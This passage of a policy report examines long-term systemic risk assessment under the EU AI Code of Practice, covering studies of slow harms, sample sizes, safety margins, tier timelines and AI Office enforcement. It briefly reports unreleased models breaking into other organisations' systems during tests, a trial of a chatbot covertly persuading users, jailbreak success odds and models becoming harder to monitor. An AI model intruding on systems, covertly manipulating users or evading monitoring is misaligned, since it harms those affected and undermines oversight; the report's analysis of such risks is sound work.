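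The best long-run study of this kind, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), analysed 30 months of records on 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one Chinese county. The share of students using generative AI rose from almost zero in 2022 to about 80 per cent in June 2025. The local education bureau surveyed students about when they had started using it, and the researchers compared users' results with those of students who never had.

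Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 per cent higher, and they spent an average of 45 minutes per assignment, down from 64. A provider that looked only at homework would have recorded a success. Over the same period, their scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20 per cent. Scores in the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of material, fell by 24 and 18 per cent respectively, but the full loss took about two years to appear. Among all students who had adopted AI by June 2025, many of them recently, the average loss in each entrance exam was only 7 per cent. A single survey at that point would have found less than half of the eventual effect.

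The evidence from the monthly exams is fairly strong. Adopters and non-adopters had almost identical scores and trends before adoption, and the loss also appeared in county-wide exams that individual teachers could not make easier. The entrance-exam evidence is weaker because each student sat these exams only once or twice. Students also chose whether to use AI and had to remember when they began. The losses were concentrated among the 81 per cent of users who seemed to have AI do their homework, while users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. An assessor should therefore record how people use a model as well as whether they use it.

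A provider can create a better natural experiment by deciding at random who gets access first. The Code already lists gradually expanding access, based on post-market monitoring, as an example of a safety measure. A provider with 200 interested agencies could randomly choose half to supply in 2027, supply the rest in 2028, and test caseworkers in both groups. After 2028, it could only compare agencies that had used the model for longer with those that had used it for less time, but this would still show whether the harm grows with time.

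### Long randomised trials

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of cause, but trials described as longitudinal are often far shorter than a five-year horizon. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people for five days and found that personalised models changed how they sought advice and shared information. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of chatting on the companion app Replika with a non-AI activity. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) tracked loneliness, socialising and emotional dependence for four weeks.

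However, a first impression can reverse in as little as four weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of a model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and friendly, which were made by adjusting the model's internal activity. The study assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to talk to one version only once.

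At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health, and people who talked to the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points. This sadness grew over the month, but mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it is unclear whether it would have kept growing. The trial still shows why a provider should not judge emotional dependence from users' ratings of single conversations.

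#### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most relevant trial for the political information example, and one of the longest, is reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

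Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero on this question. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was small and barely statistically significant. Seven weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

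The covert method failed partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40 per cent of the group never encountered such an argument. Those who did changed their views little. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views did not change any more.

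Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, in which everyone has a persuasive conversation, probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is convincing for covert campaigns on a single issue, but less reassuring for the political information example, in which voters raise politics themselves and the assistants' errors affect many subjects. Some of those voters would have long political conversations, which resemble the open condition more closely. The covert result is compatible with the earlier assumption that slanted answers change one vote in a hundred, but also with no change at all. A provider needs to measure both how much a political conversation changes opinions and how often its users have one.

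A study of an accumulative harm should also measure how long the change lasts. In a separate test during the trial, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Participants' opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Two measurements cannot show whether the remaining shift would fade or persist, so such a study needs at least three, spread over a much longer time.

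### How many people a study needs

Even a 1-point change in opinion can matter when a model has many users, but detecting it takes a very large study. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering yes in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent significance level, meaning a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the model has no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a change from 50 to 51 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group.

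| Change from 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 21 points | 80 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many participants. The covert persuasion trial had a standard error of 1.36 points on the yes-or-no question, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 3.8 points or more. A provider that runs a study of this size and detects no effect should report the largest effect it could have missed rather than claim there was none.

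A baseline reduces the number of people a study needs. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer reduces the required number by about 64 per cent, from 39,000 per group to 14,000. Dropout means the provider has to recruit more people than that. If a fifth of the remaining members leave a panel each year, only about a third are left after five years, so the provider would have to recruit about 43,000 people per group to finish with 14,000. Recruiting more people does not correct the bias that arises if the people most harmed are the most likely to leave. Exam results and other official records avoid much of this problem, because they cover people who would never answer a survey.

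Studies that assign whole agencies need still more people because colleagues tend to have similar results. With 50 caseworkers per agency and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' results, the required number of people rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Without a baseline measurement, detecting a 5-point change in the share who pass a test unaided would take about 108 agencies in each group. A large provider with public-sector customers could feasibly do that, but detecting a 1-point change would take about 2,700.

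Providers also have to guard against false alarms. A provider that tests 20 independent indicators at the 5 per cent significance level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one alarm even if nothing has changed. It should name its two or three main indicators in advance and use the others to suggest further research.

### Models that are replaced or retired

A panel study that ends when a provider replaces its model will miss harms that take five years to develop. It can avoid this by following the same people across model changes and recording which models they used and when. Strömberg and colleagues took a similar approach, counting the months since each student first used any AI tool, although the students used several products that improved during the study. This method cannot show which model caused a harm, but it suits an assessment of a whole model family.

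A provider can also apply results from earlier models to later ones by measuring the trait that causes the harm. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for how actively each sought a relationship with the user. On their experiment's scale, where 0 was the unmodified model and 1 the warmest version, the typical 2025 model scored 0.28. If a provider's next model scored 0.5, the provider could use the trial's results to predict the model's likely effect before running another trial. The provider would still need to check the prediction, since a new model may differ in other ways and people adapt. Among the Chinese students, the exam loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 16 per cent by June 2025.

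A model's retirement is harder to deal with because it ends the Code's monitoring duty. A model sold for 18 months would be retired before the full loss in the entrance exams appeared. The duties to keep documents for five or ten years do not fill this gap, because they do not require the provider to find out what happens to former users.

A provider with a newer model can continue the panel as part of that model's assessment. Measure 3.1 calls for information that is not tied to a particular model and lists surveys among the methods, and Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take account of information about similar models. A provider that may leave the market would do better to pay a university or public institute in advance to run the study for a fixed number of years, and to obtain participants' consent at the start to be contacted later. The next version of the Code could require this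 arrangement for any risk that a signatory has described as slow to appear and hard to reverse.

### Comparisons when nearly everyone uses AI

By June 2025, only about a fifth of the Chinese students had never used generative AI. A third of the adults in the British trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. A provider that looks for people who have never used AI in 2029 will find few, and they will probably differ from everyone else in age, income or outlook.

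A provider can instead compare different amounts or kinds of use, as the British trial did with its warmer and colder models. It might randomly give some users a version that asks for their answer before giving its own, then test everyone's unaided skills a year later. Records from before 2022 can provide a baseline. These methods don't show what society would be like without AI, but a provider mostly needs to know the effects of the design choices it can make.

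Comparing users with non-users fails when a harm reaches both groups. If local newsrooms close because their readers have moved to AI assistants, people who never use an assistant also lose their local news. Researchers would find both groups equally badly informed and could wrongly conclude that the assistants had no effect. Strömberg and colleagues checked for this problem by testing whether non-users did worse in classes where more students used AI, and found no sign of it. To detect the harm from newsroom closures, the provider should compare regions where reliance on assistants grew quickly with regions where it grew slowly.

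### Indicators shared across providers

Each provider has data only on its own users, and many people use several assistants. If two providers each have 50 million users in the EU, they may have between 50 and 100 million distinct users in total. When a user leaves, the provider may not know whether that person has stopped using AI or moved to a competitor. These gaps make it harder to measure the total harm, and therefore each provider's share of it.

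Providers could solve much of this by paying for one independent survey panel across the EU. Its members would answer the same questions each year, such as which source they use most for political news, and take the same short tests without AI. Members could also consent to share their conversation records from every assistant they use. The organiser would publish combined results and keep each company's figures confidential, which would reduce the competition-law risks that also affect pooled forecasts. Recital (e) of the Code supports such cooperation by encouraging signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure and to agree to exchange information about risks.

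Some shared indicators need no user data. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send chatbots the same prompts over time and look for answers that become more politicised. If auditors asked the four leading assistants the same 500 questions about national politics every month, in every EU language, they could also see whether all four leave out the same facts. Such shared omissions are one of the early signs of concentrated reliance in the political information example, and they could appear years before a disputed election.

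## Deciding, reporting and updating on the basis of a long-term assessment

A long-term estimate is seldom precise enough to justify releasing a model permanently. It is more useful for deciding how long a release is acceptable, and on what terms. In the hospital example, the chance that criminals use the provider's models to shut down hospitals in several countries starts at 1 per cent a year and doubles annually. Suppose the provider will accept at most a 5 per cent chance that this ever happens, and that limiting access to vetted users would halve the starting risk. The table gives the cumulative probability under a central estimate and a high one, in which the risk starts twice as high and is multiplied by 2.5 each year.

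| By the end of | Everyone, central | Everyone, high | Vetted users, central | Vetted users, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Year 2 | 3.0% | 6.9% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Year 3 | 6.9% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| Year 5 | 28% | 88% | 15% | 53% |

On the central estimate, the provider can offer access to everyone for two years or to vetted users for three. On the high estimate, those periods fall to one year and two. A cautious provider could therefore release the model to vetted users now and plan to withdraw it, or add stronger safeguards, within two years. This assumes that withdrawal ends the risk and that the provider will carry out the plan. The plan is credible only if customers know the end date and the company can afford to lose the income.

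### Acceptance criteria

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable and must describe and justify its criteria in its Framework. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include tiers based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Tiers can also incorporate risk estimates, so the provider could combine its cyber tier with the 5 per cent limit.

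A signatory can use other criteria for risks it has identified itself where tiers are unsuitable, as they are for most slow harms. For example, it might accept the risk to caseworkers' skills as long as unaided test scores at agencies using the model stay within five points of scores at agencies that don't use it. It should set this margin before it sees any results.

The signatory must also judge the overall risk. Five independent risks of 4 per cent each would all fall below a 5 per cent limit, but the chance that at least one of the harms occurs is 18 per cent.

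Signatories to the Code must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed, and keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks. These duties partly answer Martino Lena's objection, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), that providers decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these choices as decisions. But the Code doesn't expressly require signatories to report which stricter criteria they considered and rejected. A provider that wants the AI Office to trust a five-year judgement should volunteer this.

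### Setting the safety margin

The safety margin must allow for later changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment and safeguards that fail. A model may gain capabilities after its assessment, for instance through new tools. Errors include tests that miss some of the model's capabilities, and Samwald and colleagues also mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If models have typically reached past tiers in 70 per cent of the forecast time, a forecast of 13 months should become about nine. Few providers have such a record yet, but "similar assessments" can reasonably include other people's forecasts.

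A provider's margin should include a separate allowance for safeguard failure, based on tests of all its safeguards together against attackers who keep trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further layers of protection, but it shows how much repeated attempts can matter.

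A provider can set the margin by choosing a trigger for action below the tier. If the tier is 160-hour challenges, safeguards take nine months to build and task length doubles every four months, the provider has to act 2.25 doublings early, at about 34 hours. If its tests may understate the model's ability by a factor of 1.5, the trigger falls to about 22 hours. Anyone can check whether a model has passed such a trigger, but the right trigger depends on the pace of progress. If task length began to double every two months, the trigger would be about 7 hours even before allowing for understated ability, and a model that can solve 16-hour challenges would already have passed it.

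A provider can instead compare its limit with an upper percentile of the estimate. Suppose it will accept at most 50,000 caseworkers without a skill after five years. Its central estimate is 41,000, but its 90th percentile is 60,000, meaning there is a one in ten chance of a higher number. The risk is then unacceptable, because the 90th percentile exceeds the limit. This method gives the provider a reason to do research, since a study that reduced the 90th percentile to 48,000 would make the risk acceptable. It also gives the provider a reason to overstate its certainty, so an outside panel should review the range. The percentile should be higher for irreversible harms.

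The margin can also be a lead time, with the provider starting to build safeguards early enough to finish before a model reaches the tier. If the work takes nine months, a forecast of 13 to 23 months does not guarantee four months to spare, because a model could reach the tier outside that range. The fuller forecast, which allowed for progress to speed up or slow down, gives about a 23 per cent chance that a model reaches the tier within nine months and a 45 per cent chance within 13. Waiting four months before starting would therefore almost double the chance of finishing too late.

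For sudden harms, it makes sense to convert the lead time into a trigger score, because staff can test for a score at any time. Slow harms often have no score to test for, so an upper percentile suits them better.

### When a risk will soon be unacceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first take measures to ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable". It has to add safeguards, repeat the assessment and, where necessary, restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model. "Soon" can mean the time the signatory needs to fix the problem, plus a margin. On this reading, a risk that will become unacceptable in eight months already counts if the safeguards take nine months.

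The rule covers development and internal use as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how little time a company may have to prepare safeguards between one risk tier and the next. OpenAI's safety framework has two tiers, High and Critical, and the company first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. A company that had started nine months of work on safeguards when it reached High would have finished about three months late.

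OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It had also paused some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many workloads were still waiting for safer computing environments on 18 August, and the largest planned training run was on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

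OpenAI allowed a sensible margin for uncertainty about the tests by acting when it could not rule out that the model had reached the tier. It did much worse on lead time, because it was still building some of the safeguards when it needed them.

### Releases that a provider cannot reverse

A provider that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) cannot withdraw the model. Users can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and may combine it with tools that did not exist at release. The release decision therefore has to cover every year in which people might still use the model. In the hospital example, a provider that controls access could withdraw the model after two years, at a cumulative risk of 3 per cent. If it had published the weights, it would have to accept a cumulative risk of 28 per cent over five years, plus any risk after that.

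Supporters of open release often have a good argument that publishing a model's weights adds little risk if an equally capable model is already available for download. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. But the argument doesn't apply to the first company to publish weights at a new level of capability. That company can follow one of the Code's examples and withhold the weights at first, then use a year or two of monitoring to decide whether to publish them.

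Slow harms also make it harder to withdraw access to a model. Once the welfare agency can no longer decide difficult cases without the model, withdrawing it would also cause harm. A provider that relies on withdrawal as a safeguard should therefore ask such customers from the start to keep enough staff who can work without the model.

### Where the long-term findings go

| Place | What belongs there | Example |
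|---|---|---|
| Framework, Measure 1.1(2) | Tier timelines and the safeguards that each tier requires | The next cyber tier is likely between February and December 2028, and requires vetted access |
| Model Report, Measure 7.2(1) | Why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margin | The 90th percentile for lost skills is below the limit |
| Model Report, Measure 7.2(2) | Foreseeable conditions under which that justification fails | Unaided scores at client agencies fall five points behind scores elsewhere |
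| Model Report, Measure 7.3(4) | Planned development and new safeguards | A large training run ends in November, and user vetting will be ready first |
| Model Report, Measure 7.5 | Material changes in the risk landscape | A new training method has made models improve much faster |

Measure 7.2(2) is the most important of these for slow harms. When one of the listed conditions occurs, the signatory has grounds to update its Model Report, even if the model has not changed. Each condition should name a measurement, a level and the person who checks it, because a vague condition such as "a significant increase in reliance" would not give anyone a clear reason to act.

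The examples in Measure 7.5 are all technical, such as new scaling laws or model reasoning that is harder for people to read. But the measure also covers changes that result from a model's use, so a provider could report under it that local newsrooms are closing as readers move to its assistant.

If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide the information under Measures 7.2 and 7.5 without delay. These two parts should therefore make sense on their own.

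### A calendar for one provider

In a hypothetical example, a provider releases a model on 15 January 2027. Its best model can solve 16-hour cyber challenges, and it expects to reach the 160-hour tier in 13 to 23 months, between mid-February and mid-December 2028. Its safeguards take nine months to build, so it would have to start by May 2027 to be ready for the earliest date, or by March 2028 for the latest. But the model from a large training run that ends in November 2027 might reach the tier early, so the provider starts on 1 February 2027 to have the safeguards ready by then.

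The scores below are what the slower and faster trends predict for its best internal model.

| Date | Planned step | What would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Confirms its Framework, at least two weeks before release | Any open question about the criteria delays the release |
| 15 January 2027 | Releases the model and gives the AI Office its Model Report | |
| 1 February 2027 | Starts work on the safeguards, beginning with protection against theft | |
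| 15 April 2027 | Tests its best internal model, expecting 22 to 27 hours | A score above 54 hours, one doubling ahead of the faster trend, brings every later date forward |
| 15 July 2027 | Updates the Model Report, which now covers the November run, and expects 29 to 45 hours | A score above 90 hours, for the same reason |
| 1 August 2027 | Completes theft protection and internal monitoring, then starts the large run | The run waits if either is late |
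| 1 November 2027 | Completes user vetting and misuse filters, including outside tests | If they fail, the next model stays inside the company |
| 30 November 2027 | Ends the run and begins a full assessment, expecting 45 to 99 hours | If it cannot rule out 160 hours, it treats the tier as reached |
| 15 January 2028 | Completes the yearly Framework assessment, looking ahead to January 2029 | |
| 30 June 2028 | Ends the next large run, expecting 91 to 332 hours | |
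| 15 December 2028 | If no model has reached the tier, records the error and revises its forecasting method | |

Theft protection comes first because METR's template requires it before development, but requires customer checks only before external deployment.

If the provider starts early and the tier arrives only in December 2028, the safeguards will have been ready for more than 13 months, and some may need replacing. Safeguards can also be expensive to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the computation it monitors. The Code lets signatories stage their security measures in line with capabilities, so the provider can limit running costs by building everything early but turning on the most expensive parts only as scores rise.

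Several events would require an update before the next date in the calendar:

- A model scores more than one doubling ahead of the faster trend.
- The safeguards fall more than a month behind schedule, or testers find a reliable way around them.
- The provider plans to give the released model new tools or much more computing power. It must then complete the assessment and the updated report before customers get the change.
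- A serious incident or near miss involves its model or a similar one. The Hugging Face break-in could count for other companies with comparable models.
- One of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2(2) occurs.

The first two are the provider's own rules, while the others follow the Code's examples of grounds for updating a Model Report. The provider must complete an update within a reasonable time after learning of the problem, and give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

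### Who should own the assessment

Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this allocation because, according to the report, it most needs clarification. The report interprets the Code's wording and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist.

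Under the Code, one arrangement is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the whole process. Executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and carries out risk assessments, but must not also run research or products. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works.

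Under this arrangement, the chief risk officer should be in charge of the long-term assessment, including the tier timelines. A head of research knows most about future models but would suffer most from a forecast that delays them. The research team should therefore supply the data, and the risk officer should draw the conclusions. If they disagree about a date, the board committee should see both dates and the reasons for each.

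Everyone who wrote a five-year assessment may have left the provider before the five years end. The provider should therefore assign the assessment to a post rather than to a named person or to one model's team, which may break up when the model is retired. Measure 8.2 requires management bodies to oversee the allocation of money, staff, information and computing power. The board can use this oversight to protect long panel studies, which a later manager might otherwise end just before the results arrive.

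### What providers have published about future risk

Before the Code, companies wrote much more in their public safety policies about what they would do at a tier than about when they expected to reach it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine elements of these policies, including conditions for halting development and rules for updating the policy, but not forecasts of when a company will reach higher tiers. METR's later template for the Code includes a section for these forecasts.

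OpenAI's documents fit this pattern. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release at the High tier, and also during development at the Critical tier. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Code and with Californian law. The Astra announcements describe the tests and safeguards for that model in unusual detail. In them, OpenAI says only that later models "will demand more of us", and gives no tier or date that anyone could check.

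*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review of the published policies, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18 per cent. The criteria draw on nuclear power, aviation and finance, so a low score does not mean that a company has broken the Code. The review also found that the policies fell short of what the AI industry itself has shown to be achievable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight companies with Measure 4.1 but lists no published frameworks for three of them, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

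### Loosened criteria and other failures

The most serious failure is to loosen the criteria as a model approaches a tier. The pressure to do so is greatest then, because the company has already paid for the training and can see what a delay would cost. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached the highest tier. The changes announced by then made its safeguards stricter, but the case shows that a company can revise its rules just as they start to restrict it.

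The April 2025 revision is more worrying. It dropped persuasion, although a signatory to the Code would still need tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, such a clause lets one careless company weaken the standards of others.

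Criteria sometimes need to change, because a tier based on an outdated test protects nobody. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it argued that the best policies can adapt along with the technology. To distinguish an improvement from a loosening made for convenience, the provider can apply both the old and the new criteria to its next model. If only the new ones permit release, the board committee should have to approve the change, and the provider should record the reason in the changelog. A provider could also promise not to relax any criterion within a year of the earliest date in its tier timeline.

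Some providers define a tier without deciding what they will do when a model reaches it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post criticizing the 2025 revision, pointed out that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities. About 16 months later, OpenAI was still building parts of that response while Astra was on hold.

A provider can also use up its safety margin without admitting it. Suppose it set the trigger at 34 hours, well below the tier at 160, to leave enough time to prepare the safeguards. If a model then scores 40, managers may argue that the tier is still far away, but every month they spend arguing makes it more likely that the safeguards will be late.

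Restricting access can also create a false sense of security. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, evaluations have mostly covered standard releases and have less consistently covered trusted-access programmes, in which selected users may get a model with fewer limits. A provider that chooses trusted access because of a long-term risk should separately assess the version those users will get, and again whenever it admits a new group of users.

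## How the AI Office and outside evaluators can check an assessment

Suppose a provider estimates in its January 2027 Model Report that a large hospital shutdown has a 28 per cent chance of happening within five years, and decides to offer open access for two years. The outcome may not be known until 2032, and a single outcome would be weak evidence of whether the estimate was good. But an official can check within weeks whether the provider had good reasons for the estimate, using the provider's data, documents and sometimes its models, all of which the AI Office can demand.

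### What the AI Office can demand

| Article | Power | Use in checking a long-term assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level | Brings in evidence from outside the provider |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information | Obtains inputs, earlier forecasts and monitoring data |
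| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | Tests the capabilities on which a tier timeline depends |
| 93 | The Commission can request compliance or safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Changes the release if the risk is too high |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Punishes breaches, misleading answers and refusals of access |

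Article 91 is probably the most useful power for slow harms, because the provider's panel data may reveal a loss of skill that no test of the model can. The other powers are less suited to these harms, because the scientific panel may struggle to present a gradual loss of skill as "concrete" and "identifiable", and the Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

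*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on access. It lets the European Commission ask for everything the provider's own employees can use, including source code and weights, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare its next model for the same questions.

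The regulation also gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day a continuing breach ends. If a provider's breach ends when it withdraws a model in June 2028, the period expires in June 2033, perhaps just as the harm becomes obvious. A request for information restarts the five years, but the total can't exceed ten years unless there are court proceedings. The AI Office therefore has a practical reason to ask about slow harms early.

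### Enforcement since August 2026

Mätzler reports that the first formal requests for information, dated 24 August 2026, included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the subjects in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how providers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It did not write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

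Virkkunen mentioned no questions about forecasts or slow harms. Since then, sudden incidents have taken up much of the AI Office's attention. In October, it emerged that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

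Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the two companies' replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. This matters for tier timelines because a company may have a dangerous model for months before selling it. If the exemption covers those months, the AI Office would have to rely largely on what signatories have voluntarily agreed to do during development.

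The office also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), though Fortune (2026) reported a few days later that the EU was expanding the office. If ten providers each sent two reports a year, and a thorough review took three people eight weeks, the reviews would use about 30 per cent of the unit's working time. The unit could manage that only by neglecting other work, so it will probably have to review some assessments thoroughly and skim the rest.

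The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which could help it choose. An employee can use it to report that managers dropped an unwelcome forecast, which an official could not tell from the finished document.

### What a reviewer can test now

A reviewer should start by recalculating the result. With a starting hazard of 1 per cent that doubles every year, the reviewer can confirm the five-year figure of 28 per cent in a minute. If the stated inputs give a different answer, the assessment has left out an assumption. Some of the most important assumptions, such as the provider's willingness to withdraw the model after two years, are not numbers.

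The reviewer should next ask for all of the provider's earlier forecasts, with their scores, because a provider that chooses which to show will tend to choose the ones that scored well. Even a short record can be informative. Suppose a provider has published ten ranges, each with a stated 80 per cent chance of containing the true value, and only four contained it. If the ranges had been sound and the errors independent, the chance of four or fewer successes would be below 1 per cent. Six or fewer would occur about 12 per cent of the time, so six successes would be unremarkable. Errors in AI forecasts are often related, so a poor score is a reason to ask for wider ranges and does not prove bad faith.

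The reviewer can test whether the conclusion holds under different inputs by calculating which inputs would bring the risk up to the provider's limit. The provider accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of the shutdown and estimates 3 per cent over two years. If the hazard doubles annually, the two-year risk reaches 5 per cent when the starting hazard is about 1.7 per cent. If the starting hazard is 1 per cent, it would have to quadruple in a year for the risk to reach 5 per cent. The reviewer should therefore spend most of the time checking the starting hazard, although growth was the more important input over five years. If the provider's evidence cannot rule out a starting hazard of 1.7 per cent, the decision isn't safe.

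It is harder to tell whether a provider looked for evidence against its conclusion. A reviewer can ask what finding would have changed the decision, then check whether any of the provider's studies could have produced it. The reviewer can also search the literature independently for an hour or two. For example, if a provider claims that AI does not weaken skills, and cites the one experiment that found no later decline but not the large study of Chinese students, it either searched badly or left out a study it knew about. If the provider used an expert panel, the reviewer can request the individual estimates and look for dissent.

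Finally, the reviewer can ask another team to reproduce the result. If that team has the provider's data and code, it can find mistakes in the calculation. A stronger test is to give the team the question and the raw evidence, but not the provider's model or answer. If the provider's range is 5 to 40 per cent and the second team estimates 60 per cent, the provider's range is probably too narrow. Agreement is less informative, because both teams may rely on the same incomplete incident data.

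RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* covers how to design, implement, run and document the model tests that parts of an assessment rely on. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it.

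### A checklist for reviewers

| What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The provider justifies the period for each risk | Every risk stops at 12 months |
| The list includes harms that build up slowly | Only the four specified risks appear |
| Someone could later tell whether each harm has happened | The definition relies on words such as "significant" |
| Every estimate has a stated source, date and reason | The stated inputs do not give the stated result |
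| The provider has scored all its earlier forecasts | Old forecasts disappear when the Framework changes |
| The conclusion survives plausible changes to several inputs at once | The provider changed one input at a time, by small amounts |
| The provider looked for contrary evidence | No study or expert in the report disagrees with it |
| Another team can reproduce the result | The team needs unwritten explanations from the original staff |
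| Measurements began before release | The baseline comes from people who already use the model |
| Each study states the smallest effect it could detect | "No effect found" appears without that figure |
| The provider set its limits before seeing the results | A limit moved shortly after a model came close to it |
| Outside evaluators had enough access and freedom | The provider chose the tests and could block the findings |
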